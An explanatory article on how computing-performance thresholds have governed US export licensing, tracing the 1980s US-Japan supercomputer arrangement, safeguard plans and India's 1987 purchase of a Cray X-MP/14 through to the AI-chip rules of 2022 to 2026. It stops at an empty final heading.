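# Performance thresholds in export licensing, from the Cray supercomputers of the 1980s to AI chips

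## How export licensing by computing performance works

The United States decides which computers its companies may sell abroad partly by how fast they are. In 1987 it agreed to sell India a Cray X-MP/14, a supercomputer with one processor, instead of the two-processor X-MP/24 India had requested. Since 2022 it has used a similar measure to decide which AI chips may go to China. A fixed threshold may not track what a buyer can do with a machine as hardware and software improve.

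A performance threshold is a computing speed, set by a rule, above which an export needs a licence or faces a stricter review.

### Licences and the officials who grant them

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants or refuses licences for computers. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), Commerce has nine days after an application is registered to grant it, deny it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. A department that receives one has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection.

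When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that dislikes the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the President. The interagency appeals must end within 90 days of registration, but the President has no deadline. A 1995 executive order established this procedure, so its time limits did not apply to the cases of the 1980s.

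Commerce's authority covers "dual-use" goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual Use" and Other Types of Items Subject to the EAR* (the EAR are the Export Administration Regulations) defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The State Department handles most weapons proper. The Cray that India wanted was a clear case of dual use. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described it in December 1986 as a machine that could predict weather or design nuclear weapons. An Indian government spokesman said India needed it for monsoon and other agricultural research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

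How strict an export control is depends on both its licence requirement, which determines whether an exporter has to apply for a licence, and its review policy, which determines how officials treat the application. Officials may judge each application on its facts, which is called case-by-case review, or apply a presumption of denial and refuse it unless there is a special reason to grant it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of 15 January 2026, moved the review of direct exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips below two limits. The limits are a total processing performance (TPP, a rating that combines a chip's speed with the bit length of its arithmetic) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves to and from the chip's memory) of 6,500 gigabytes per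 second. Applicants also have to meet conditions unrelated to speed. For example, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory has to test the product before it leaves the country. The rule did not change which chips need a licence, so Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, still needs one for China.

BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore prevents some sales by discouraging firms from applying, so the number of refused licences understates its effect.

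A performance threshold can determine whether an export needs a licence or how licence applications are reviewed. The 2026 limits are part of the review policy. In 1992, the US Commerce Department required a licence for any computer rated above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

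A licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get a comparable machine elsewhere. Officials call this foreign availability, and since 1969 Congress has told the government to consider it. During the Cold War, Western states addressed the problem mainly through CoCom, a committee that coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc and China. From 1949 its members met in Paris, kept a common list of goods and could block one another's sales. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is weaker because each member decides for itself and may sell what another has refused to sell. CoCom never targeted India, so the countries that made supercomputers needed another way to coordinate sales there.

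### Vector supercomputers and AI chips

Early computers worked on one number at a time. A vector supercomputer fills a pipeline with a sequence of numbers and processes them as on an assembly line, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Need for Speed*. The Cray-1, which reached the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1976, held its numbers in rows of 64 and could feed the results of one operation into the next before finishing the row, according to IEEE's *Vector processors*. Its successor, the X-MP, had up to four processors in one cabinet.

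This design suits simulation. Programs that model the atmosphere or a shock wave in metal divide space into small cells and repeatedly apply the same equations to every cell. Weapons designers wanted the machines to run such simulations. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, a supercomputer can simulate, for example, the implosive shock wave that detonates a nuclear warhead and the forces on a missile from launch to impact. Los Alamos received an X-MP in 1983. Archer's *Seventy Years of Computing in the Nuclear Weapons Program* (2017) estimates that the US weapons programme used Cray vector machines for about 30 years.

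Codebreakers were the other major customers. The National Security Agency, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, ran an X-MP/24 from 1983 to 1993. NSA's *Computer Development* (2021) calls it arguably the most powerful computer in the world when it was delivered. The US government would not release this model to India, as an Indian minister confirmed in *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament.

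An AI accelerator does a narrower kind of work. The best-known ones are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images for games. An AI model consists largely of very big tables of numbers. Training the model means adjusting those numbers until its answers improve, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying tables together. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs do this better than ordinary processors because they carry out many operations in parallel. Each of the special circuits that Nvidia introduced in 2017 could multiply two four-by-four tables, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, in a single tick of the chip's clock.

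AI work can also use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, where physical simulation often needs 64. Chip designers have followed the demand for low-precision arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while their 64-bit speed took 2.05 to 3.79 years to double. A performance rating therefore has to favour one kind of arithmetic or the other. The standard that Wassenaar members approved in December 2005 counts only operations of 64 bits or more, so it measures capacity for weapons simulation reasonably well but capacity for AI poorly.

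The military case for controlling AI chips is broader than the case for controlling Crays. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rules since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models, the most capable ones, whether for military or civilian purposes. The concern is the model itself, which its owner can put to many uses, rather than a single calculation like the warhead simulation in the case of Crays.

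### Peak performance, real speed and strategic value

Thresholds use peak performance, the most operations per second that a machine could perform in theory. Anyone with the machine's specifications can calculate it. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado had a four-processor X-MP from 1986 to 1990. Each processor could execute two instructions every 8.5 nanoseconds, or about 235 million a second, which gives 941 million for all four. The machine averaged 225 million on the centre's actual programs, about a quarter of its peak, and NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP* treats this as a high proportion. Machines fall short of their peak because processors lose time waiting for data and some parts of a program cannot run in parallel.

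GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the audit office of Congress, makes the same point about MTOPS. A higher rating means more raw speed in principle, but it does not give "the actual performance of a given machine for a given application". A later GAO report, which McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise, objected that the rating left out the connections between a computer's parts and the time it takes to fetch data from memory. Leaving out memory matters more each year for AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that memory bandwidth doubles about every 3.3 years, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubles in less than half that time, so a program that depends on memory gains much less from a new chip than the peak figure suggests.

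A computer's peak speed can differ from its speed in use, and neither is the same as its strategic value. Suppose a computer needs an export licence if its peak speed exceeds 800 million operations per second. Machine A, with a peak of 1,000 million, needs a licence, while machine B, with a peak of 600 million, does not. On a program that simulates a shock wave, A spends most of its time waiting for data and achieves 100 million, while B has faster memory and achieves 240 million. B therefore finishes in ten days a job that takes A 24 days, even though only A needs a licence.

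The same computer can have much more military value to one buyer than to another. Suppose two countries buy machine B, which runs the simulation in ten days for both of them. One country has tested nuclear weapons, so it can check the simulation against measurements from real explosions and use it to design a smaller warhead. The other has never held a test and gains little of military value, because it cannot tell whether the output is right.

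### What a threshold takes for granted

Officials set a threshold to withhold a strategic capability, but they can only write a performance rating into the rule. The threshold therefore depends on three assumptions: that the rating predicts the machine's real speed, that this speed determines whether some task is feasible, and that the task gives the buyer a strategic capability it would otherwise lack.

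Performance thresholds are useful despite their flaws because an exporter can calculate a rating before shipping anything, without guessing at the buyer's intentions. End-use controls, which depend on what an item is for or who will have it, are hard to police. GAO found that inspections after delivery could confirm a computer's location but not how its owner used it. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, supporters of MTOPS argued that it gave everyone a common classification for any type of computer, and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

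Even a perfect measure of speed could not separate peaceful from military work. In a table that McLoughlin and Fergusson reprint from research at Stanford University, nuclear blast simulation takes roughly 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS and weather forecasting takes 20,000 to 22,000. A threshold high enough to allow exports of computers for weather forecasting would therefore also allow exports of computers that can simulate nuclear blasts.

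Beyond this, the chain can break in four ways.

Ordinary products can come to exceed a fixed performance threshold. *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, a history of the two weapons laboratories as computer customers, uses "supercomputer" to mean the fastest arithmetic machines possible with current technology. That standard rises as technology improves, but a numerical threshold stays the same until someone changes the rule. By 2004 most new desktop computers had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, some thirty to sixty times the 1992 threshold. Had that threshold still applied, refusing a licence would have done little to stop a buyer from getting similar computing power in shops. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a January 2026 BIS statement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But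 raising a threshold also frees every machine between the old and new limits from that control, including any that are still well suited to a weapons programme.

Buyers can also cluster machines that each fall below the threshold, linking them to work on one problem. GAO described this in 1998, along with the related method of adding processors to a computer after delivery. It asked government agencies whether countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines in this way, and the agencies offered no evidence that they had. A year later, a committee of the House of Representatives reported that Chinese users were clustering lower-end computers. A cluster rarely performs as well as the sum of its machines' ratings suggests, because the machines have to exchange results over slower connections. The size of the loss depends on the program. The AI chip rules now set a threshold for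 whole installations as well as for chips. Morrison Foerster reports that since November 2026 a licence has been required for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with a total of more than 12 million TPP.

Software can improve while the hardware and its rating stay the same. In early 1987 scientists at the atmospheric research centre adapted their climate model to use all four processors of the X-MP at once, and simulations ran 3.7 times faster than on one. Archer notes that Los Alamos had to rewrite its weapon codes for vector machines. In both cases, programmers were using more of the machine's rated speed. A better method can also reduce the number of operations a task needs, so that a job that once required a computer above the licensing threshold becomes feasible on one below it.

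The scarce input may also be something other than computing. AI models depend on algorithms and training data as well as chips, and nuclear weapons programmes often lack test results. According to GAO, the Department of Energy concluded in 1998 that the effect of a faster computer on a weapons programme depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on good test data. India and Pakistan had both carried out underground nuclear tests that May, and the department thought they might now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than before. It judged personal computers adequate for a country working on its first, simple bomb.

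## The 1984 supercomputer arrangement between the United States and Japan

CoCom let its members set their own policies on sales to buyers outside the Soviet bloc and China. This mattered little for supercomputers while American firms made nearly all of them, because the United States could set the terms of a sale alone. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, writes that Japan became able to manufacture them in the early 1980s. A buyer whom the United States refused could then try a Japanese company.

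On 16 March 1984 the Senior Interagency Group on technology transfer decided to seek an agreement with Japan, according to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers from August 1985, since declassified. The officials worried about the use of supercomputers as well as their sale. Refusing to ship one to Moscow seemed futile if a Soviet scientist could study one or run a military program on it in another country.

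Japan agreed to attach the condition "no access for COCOM proscribed nationals" to every supercomputer export, whatever the destination. Proscribed nationals were citizens of the countries that CoCom's controls targeted. They included Chinese citizens, although American officials expected to reconsider China because relations were improving. American officials treated the existence of the arrangement as classified. By August 1985 the arrangement also included West Germany.

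Sources differ on the arrangement's purpose. McLoughlin and Fergusson call it the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputer exports explicitly for non-proliferation, and say it supplemented CoCom by covering sales to non-communist countries. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* says the two governments had cooperated since 1984 to keep supercomputers from countries seeking nuclear arsenals. The 1985 papers mention nuclear weapons design, but they treat non-communist countries mainly as places where Soviet-bloc scientists might gain access to a supercomputer. They concerned access to computers inside the United States, so they may understate the non-proliferation motive. Either way, the arrangement gave the two governments a common procedure for buyers outside CoCom's reach, such as India.

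### Access to supercomputers inside the United States

The arrangement exposed a gap in American policy, because the United States had no rule to keep citizens of proscribed countries away from supercomputers on its own soil. Japan had already refused about three dozen visa applications to keep them away from its machines. When the Japanese asked about the American policy, negotiators said it was under review. William Schneider, an under secretary of state, called a meeting for 12 August 1985 to settle a domestic policy that would be the "functional equivalent" of the international one.

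Schneider's memorandum gave three goals for the existing export restrictions:

1. No proscribed country should acquire a supercomputer.
2. Citizens of those countries should not have access to the technology for producing supercomputers.
3. They should not use Western supercomputers to learn about the technology, or to do military or intelligence work that they could not do on a lesser machine.

The third goal comes closest to the purpose of a performance threshold, which is to withhold a strategic capability. To pursue it, officials need to know which military tasks a slower computer cannot do, but the memorandum listed only broad fields: nuclear weapons design and testing, anti-submarine warfare, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme.

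Excluding the Defense Department's machines, the State Department counted 109 American-made supercomputers in the world, 65 of them in the United States. Private companies owned 30 of the 65, government installations had 29, and universities had six. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, was about to pay for four more university centres.

Officials broadly agreed that Soviet-bloc scientists were unlikely to run weapons programs on an American machine if they thought someone was watching, but often nobody was. Scientists from proscribed countries had received hundreds of hours on American supercomputers, which some officials argued was more than enough for significant military work. That argument showed only that the scientists had the opportunity to do such work. Academics who spoke to Sanger (1985) for *Curb on Campus Computers* doubted that Soviet scientists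 would reveal important military projects by running them in the United States, or that they could get enough computing time for extensive research.

At the meeting, all the agencies except two supported a strict ban on access to government-owned machines. The Energy Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the facts supporting a ban "were not well developed". Another participant replied that the Energy Department had helped to conceive and negotiate the agreement with Japan. The National Security Agency offered a briefing. The two agencies asked the group to wait until they had visited Los Alamos the following week, and Schneider agreed. Although both had only reserved judgement, the Energy Department's hesitation carried weight because it oversaw the laboratories that used supercomputers to design American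 nuclear weapons.

The officials had three options for university and private machines. They could ban access outright by denying or amending visas, ban it but let the government grant exceptions, or allow "indirect access", under which the managers of a computer centre would screen each program. Screening would let harmless joint research continue, but it would put the burden of enforcement on the managers. The working group that drafted the options also thought screening would make full restrictions on foreign sales impossible to maintain. The officials chose the outright ban as their opening position for talks with universities.

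The NSF had already written a ban on Soviet-bloc and Chinese researchers into its contracts for the four new centres, and the universities had refused to sign, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*. The NSF then offered a clause that committed each centre to whatever policy the government eventually adopted. Two centres accepted it, but Illinois and Cornell still objected, and the NSF dropped the requirement for them. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, told Sanger that it made no sense to let foreigners use machines in the United States that the government would not export to their home countries. University representatives answered that the centres did no classified work and that professors should not have to police their students and visitors. In November the American Physical Society's governing council opposed the proposed limits, as Physics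 Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* reported.

The August meeting left the security of remote terminals unresolved. The working group had proposed voluntary security measures for centres the government did not own, including passwords and physical protection for the computer and every terminal connected to it. The NSF accepted everything except the protection of remote terminals, which it called impracticable because there were so many. It suggested improving security on the "front end" computers, the smaller machines that pass users' work to the supercomputer. The group sent the question back for more thought.

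Commercial users posed a similar difficulty, because two of the 30 private machines were available for lease to any customer. An NSF lawyer told Physics Today that this was a loophole any policy would have to close. An export licence applies when a computer crosses a border, but a customer can rent time on one without having it shipped. The 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips deals with the same gap.

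### The safeguard plans attached to sales

Supercomputers were harder to monitor abroad than at home, so the exporting governments attached conditions to their use. Johnston describes the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan, negotiated in 1984, as a set of informal guidelines for exports to every country except the United States, Canada and Japan. American manufacturers negotiated over individual sales with an interagency group led by the Commerce Department. Japan created a similar system, but American companies complained that it enforced the guidelines less strictly and let Japanese firms sell in places where American companies could not.

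The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) detailed the possible conditions in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), twelve years after the original arrangement. Officials chose from the list according to the risk of each sale, so few buyers would have faced every condition. The list shows how the governments tried to control how computers were used after delivery.

The buyer had to sign a safeguard plan, and the export authorities of the buyer's country had to certify it. The plan could require security staff at the site, working under the guidance of the manufacturer's representatives. The staff would check usage logs every day, inspect any program before it ran, and stop runs to examine their output. Only the manufacturer could maintain the computer, and only its representatives had access to the spare parts. An independent consultant, paid by the buyer, would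 audit the site every quarter.

The conditions also divided the computer's work into two modes. A researcher could write and test a program in development mode once the staff had verified that its purpose matched the licence. To use the machine's full resources, the researcher had to move the program to production mode, where nobody could alter it without approval. Security staff and the manufacturer's representatives certified the program before this move. The operating system then recorded how each job ran, and inspectors could compare the resulting statistical profile with the declared purpose. A university also needed a panel of experts from each department to review requests for computer time.

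Remote terminals outside the site generally required the bureau's permission. Approved terminals needed the same physical security as the computer, a dedicated line, and tight limits on how much computing they could use. The NSF had rejected precautions of this sort as impracticable for American universities in 1985.

These safeguards are much more intrusive than the post-delivery inspections that GAO later examined. They also need so much labour for each machine that a government could not apply them to every office workstation. Johnston judges that the system was effective until the mid-to-late 1980s because the computers were large, few in number and dependent on the manufacturer for support.

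Later safeguard plans were less strict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, which the bureau updated after a 2006 rule change, required only a certification from most commercial buyers. It still prohibited unauthorized remote "computational access", which it defined as the ability to create, load or execute a program. Looking up stored data or entering a bank transaction did not count. Safeguard plans remain part of American export regulations, according to the copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026.

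### From informal guidelines to 195 MTOPS

The arrangement began without a public numerical definition of a supercomputer. With so few models on the market, officials and manufacturers could discuss them individually.

CoCom did use numbers for ordinary computers. Its older measure was the "processing data rate", which rated how fast a machine processed data. Its members agreed on new computer rules in 1984, but even then American officials disagreed about what the numbers meant. According to Tech Insider's *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Defense Department officials spoke of a "red line" at a processing data rate of 48 million, while a Commerce official said that CoCom had explicitly rejected such a line. Another Commerce official would not say whether computers in a lower band, between 5 and 15, could be exported freely. He said this depended on the model,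 including whether it had a hard disk and was built for rough conditions.

By the late 1980s other kinds of machine were reaching supercomputer speeds, and the Defense Department was trying to control their resale from allied countries to the Eastern bloc. According to Johnston, manufacturers pressed for a fixed definition of a supercomputer that would limit the department's power to interfere. Congress set the threshold at 160 megaflops, or 160 million floating-point operations per second, in the trade act of 1988. (Scientific programs use floating-point arithmetic for very large and very small numbers.) NCAR's Cray X-MP had about 235 megaflops per processor, so even a one-processor version would have counted as a supercomputer.

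In 1990 the Commerce Department replaced the single threshold with three, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, and applied them to different groups of countries according to proliferation risk. The same machine could then count as a supercomputer when exported to one country but not to another.

The next revision changed the unit as well as the number. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991) announced that the United States and Japan had concluded consultations on 6 June 1991 and defined a supercomputer as a computer above 195 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) explains that an exporter calculates the rate of each computing element, adjusts it for the length of the numbers it handles, and then combines the elements into one rating. The method also rates processors that have no floating-point arithmetic. Because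 MTOPS and megaflops are different measures, the change from 160 or 300 megaflops to 195 MTOPS cannot be read as a simple rise or fall.

The 1991 statement focused the arrangement on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. Sales to many friendly countries would become easier, which mattered commercially because most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan. Countries that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including India, faced strict safeguards and might be refused permission for some uses. The United States and Japan would consult each other before exporting any supercomputer to such a country. They also hoped to bring in European governments whose companies were starting to make supercomputers.

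Changing a shared threshold requires both governments' consent. In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan objected and would accept no more than 1,500, the level the United States adopted in its February 1994 rule. American companies had earlier complained that Japan was too lax. However, according to the Wisconsin Project, the State Department proposed in 1995 to end the arrangement unless Japan relaxed its controls.

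### The National Academies' case against a fixed line

The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) argued in detail against definitions like the 195 MTOPS one, which appeared the same year. The subpanel was a group of specialists advising a larger study of export controls. Its chairman, Seymour Goodman, later co-wrote the 1995 Stanford study of computer thresholds. The subpanel first asked whether a government could control a product at all. It argued that trying to control products that couldn't be controlled hurt American companies, wasted official effort and made the remaining controls less credible.

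The subpanel set aside products made mainly for the military and sorted the rest by how easily a government could keep track of them. "High-walls" products, such as supercomputers, were large, made in the tens or hundreds, traceable by serial number and dependent on the manufacturer for service. Commodities were cheap and available almost everywhere. Between them was a "middle ground" of products, such as graphics workstations and the most powerful personal computers of the day, that might have important military uses but were too portable or too easy to maintain for high walls to work.

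To keep agencies from arguing over what counted as a commodity, the subpanel proposed a test. A computer product would qualify if it met six of these eight conditions:

| Characteristic | Condition |
|---|---|
| Production | At least 1 million units made worldwide |
| Price | Less than $25,000 |
| Source countries | At least two outside CoCom |
| Distribution | At least two signs of a mass market, such as chain stores or bulk sales |
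| Substitutes | Another product can do similar tasks |
| Size | Less than 1 cubic metre |
| Purchase | The buyer needs no special qualifications |
| Service | None needed, or available from firms other than the manufacturer |

The subpanel gave a personal computer built around Intel's 80286 chip as its example of a commodity. A Cray would not qualify, because it would fail at least the conditions on production, price and size. Computing speed is not part of the test. A fast machine that sold by the million would leave the control list even if it could run a weapons simulation, because the subpanel thought controls on it would fail anyway.

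The subpanel criticized the fixed threshold of 100 megaflops that agencies were still using for supercomputers. Experts expected desktop computers to pass that speed in 1991. Safeguards suited to a room-sized Cray would then have applied to desktop machines, and the number of sites to police would have risen from a few hundred to tens of thousands, more than any agency could manage.

It proposed that the threshold should move with technology, and asked the government to consider controlling only a fixed top percentage of computers, ranked by standard benchmark tests. If there were 50,000 computers of the relevant type and the rule covered the top 1 per cent, it would apply to 500 machines. If every computer then doubled in speed, the rule would still cover 500, and the threshold would double without anyone rewriting it.

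This would keep enforcement manageable, but a given warhead simulation takes the same number of operations even as computers get faster. A threshold tied to the market would therefore eventually allow the export of a machine capable of running it. To address this, the subpanel proposed setting a lower threshold for countries of greater concern and allowing some sales of advanced systems for specific uses, with controls against diversion. It wanted to drop the Safeguard Plan within CoCom countries but did not recommend ending all controls on supercomputers.

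Its other proposal was a "sunset" provision, under which controls on a product would end after a set number of years unless an agency successfully objected. The subpanel suggested ten years for a product costing $1 million or more and two years for one costing $4,000 or less, with intermediate periods for prices in between. Computers often had a useful life of five to eight years, so the controls on a supercomputer would normally outlast its useful life. The price of computing power was falling quickly. A Sun workstation cost about $10,000 for each million instructions per second in 1985, and the latest model in 1990 cost less than $750.

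A sunset provision would also require the agency that wanted to keep a control to justify it. Under the existing procedure, someone had to show that a product was available abroad before the government would release it, and the agencies disputed what terms such as "sufficient quantity" meant. The subpanel made an exception to the sunset provision for the equipment used to manufacture computers, which it wanted licensed piece by piece for its whole life. Such equipment stayed useful much longer than the computers it produced, and withholding it limited a country's ability to build its own computers.

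## India's Cray: the 1987 change from the X-MP/24 to the X-MP/14

Reuters reported in March 1987 that India had been trying for more than two years to buy an advanced American supercomputer. Indian scientists wanted to build a model of the monsoon, feed it thousands of measurements from around the world, and produce forecasts four to ten days ahead. They preferred a Cray X-MP with two processors. According to The Christian Science Monitor, India said it needed at least two supercomputers for the work.

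ThePrint's 2026 history of the episode, *Delayed rains, a supercomputer & Rajiv Gandhi under pressure*, notes that more than 70 per cent of India's cultivated land depended on rain. A forecast of four to ten days can help a farmer decide when to sow, but it cannot predict a failed monsoon months ahead. The computer would therefore not have given early warning of the 1987 drought, when rainfall was 19 per cent below normal.

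### The deadlock over safeguards

American officials objected to the sale because they feared that the technology would end up in the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. They also feared that India might use the computer for military work against Pakistan, an American ally, or to design nuclear weapons. India denied that it was trying to build a bomb, but it had set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974. American intelligence analysts saw that test as a major step in a secret weapons programme, according to a 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

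The United States also had reasons to approve the sale. In 1985, President Reagan and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had signed a memorandum on the transfer of advanced technology, and Indian officials called the supercomputer a test of whether the United States was serious about the agreement. The State Department wanted better relations with India. Most of the resistance came from defence officials.

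The talks stalled for about a year over who would control the machine after delivery. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India said would infringe its sovereignty. India also showed interest in a Japanese supercomputer. Japan was already cooperating with the United States on such exports, and in November 1986 the two governments agreed on ground rules for competing over the Indian sale. Officials in Washington soon complained that the Japanese were not following the rules.

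In December 1986 negotiating teams led by Robert Dean and A. P. Venkateswaran reached a tentative agreement on safeguards. Its terms stayed secret, but the Monitor reported that the United States was widely believed to have dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections. People close to the talks told Reuters that both teams had conceded more than their instructions allowed and had broken off to consult their governments.

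The choice of computer was still open. India wanted one of the latest models, while some American officials were more willing to sell older technology. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, said India would not pull a machine out of an American "garbage pit".

### One processor instead of two

On 25 March 1987 the American ambassador, John Gunther Dean, arrived in New Delhi with a letter from Reagan to Gandhi. Reagan agreed to sell India a supercomputer if the two countries could settle on safeguards. Two days later the New York Times reported that the machine would be less powerful than the one India had requested. An Indian official told Reuters that if the report was true, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". The American embassy replied that India would get a powerful supercomputer "relevant to its needs".

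Press descriptions of the offer varied widely. In its account of the New York Times story, Reuters called the computer "generations inferior" to the one India had requested in one paragraph and "somewhat less powerful" in another. The milder phrase fits the X-MP/14, which had the same processor as the X-MP/24 and belonged to the same product line.

The two governments signed two agreements in New Delhi on 9 October 1987. One covered the sale of an X-MP/14, and the other set guidelines for future American computer exports to India. Gandhi was due to begin a visit to Washington on 20 October, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the deal had ended an embarrassing stalemate. Relations had suffered since Gandhi's 1985 visit, mainly because of American arms sales to Pakistan. The approaching visit helps to explain the timing of the deal, but not the choice of a machine with one processor.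 For security reasons, American officials considered the X-MP/24 too sophisticated to release, but in the press they did not identify a military calculation that needed two processors.

Even the smaller X-MP/14 was an exception to American practice, because Cray had until then sold it only to buyers in allied Western countries and to the Arabian-American Oil Company.

India's Department of Science and Technology signed the purchase contract and a software and hardware maintenance agreement with Cray Research on 5 May 1988, according to a minister's reply in the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1988). The buyer was in effect a new institution, the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi. Gandhi dedicated the machine, and NCMRWF's history of its computers gives the date as 25 March 1989.

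The United States refused to sell India an X-MP/24, then sold it an X-MP/14 that Indian forecasters used for about a decade. Some accounts say mistakenly that it refused to sell India the X-MP at all. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, show how the confusion arises. They begin by describing Cray as the supercomputer "denied to India seven years ago", and in the next sentence they describe the X-MP that the United States "grudgingly sold". India also tried to buy a second Cray, for a research institute in Bangalore, but that sale fell through.

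### What the model numbers mean

The first number in a Cray X-MP model name is the number of processors, and the second is the amount of memory in millions of eight-byte words. *The naming scheme of Cray X-MP* (Fouts, 1991) quotes this explanation from Dennis Ellis, who was writing from a Cray address. The models in a Cray Research brochure (1983) fit the pattern, as the Models 22 and 24 both had two processors, with two and four million words of memory respectively.

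The X-MP/14 therefore had one processor and the X-MP/24 had two, both with four million words of memory, or 32 million bytes. Words and bytes are easy to confuse, and another NCMRWF document gives the Indian machine's memory as 4 MB, an eighth of the true figure.

*Cray Research Supercomputers*, a May 1987 buyer's guide from the firm Datapro, lists the two models' specifications. The speeds in the last two rows of this table are estimates based on the performance of NCAR's four-processor X-MP.

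| | X-MP/14 | X-MP/24 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1 | 2 |
| Time per clock cycle | 8.5 nanoseconds | 8.5 nanoseconds |
| Main memory | 32 million bytes | 32 million bytes |
| Speed compared with a Cray-1 | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 3 to 5 times |
| Estimated peak speed | 235 megaflops | 470 megaflops |
| Estimated average speed | 56 megaflops | 112 megaflops |

The estimates for one processor are a quarter of the figures for NCAR's machine, which had a peak of 941 megaflops and an average of 225. The averages in the table are probably a little high for the machines India was considering, because the memory chips in NCAR's model had a cycle time of 34 nanoseconds, compared with 68 nanoseconds for those in the X-MP/14 and X-MP/24.

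American officials distinguished between the two models without a published performance threshold. Any threshold between 235 and 470 megaflops would have separated them, but both exceeded the limit of 160 megaflops that Congress chose the following year.

### What the second processor was worth to a forecaster

Two processors rarely finish a job twice as fast as one. NCAR's climate model, for example, ran 3.7 times as fast on four processors as on one.

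If a run of that model takes 100 hours on one processor, it takes 100 divided by 3.7, or about 27 hours, on four. With perfect sharing it would take 25. If the extra two hours come entirely from work that the processors cannot share, that work accounts for about 2.7 of the original 100 hours. The other 97.3 hours, divided by four, come to 24.3, for a total of 27. On two processors the run would take 2.7 hours plus half of 97.3, or about 51.4 hours, so the second processor makes the model about 1.95 times faster. This calculation ignores delays from processors competing for memory, but it should be close enough for a program that divides so well.

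The Monitor reported that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. It did not say which supercomputer, but if the figure applied to an X-MP/24, an X-MP/14 would have needed about nine hours and 45 minutes. On that assumption, the X-MP/14 gave India about 97 per cent of the X-MP/24's time saving. A ten-day forecast that takes 150 hours is more than six days old when it is finished, so most of it is useless, while one that takes just under ten hours still leaves more than nine days of warning.

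A forecaster could use the extra speed for more detail instead. Halving the horizontal distance between a model's grid points creates four times as many points. The model usually needs shorter time steps as well, so the work increases about eightfold. A machine 1.95 times faster can therefore make the grid only about 25 per cent finer in the same time, for example by placing points 120 kilometres apart instead of 150. The finer grid would also need more memory, and the X-MP/24 had no more than the X-MP/14.

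All of this assumes that programmers had adapted the model to use both processors, as NCAR's scientists had. Otherwise, a second processor could run another job at the same time but could not speed up a forecast.

India took years to make full use of the one processor it got. *Pathways on Numerical Weather Prediction for Weather Services in India* (Mohanty, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) dates the centre's medium-range forecasting system to June 1994, after extensive experiments and adaptation and more than five years after the dedication. The computer made the work possible, but for most of that time the lack of a working forecasting system held the centre back, rather than the lack of a second processor.

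### The answer to parliament

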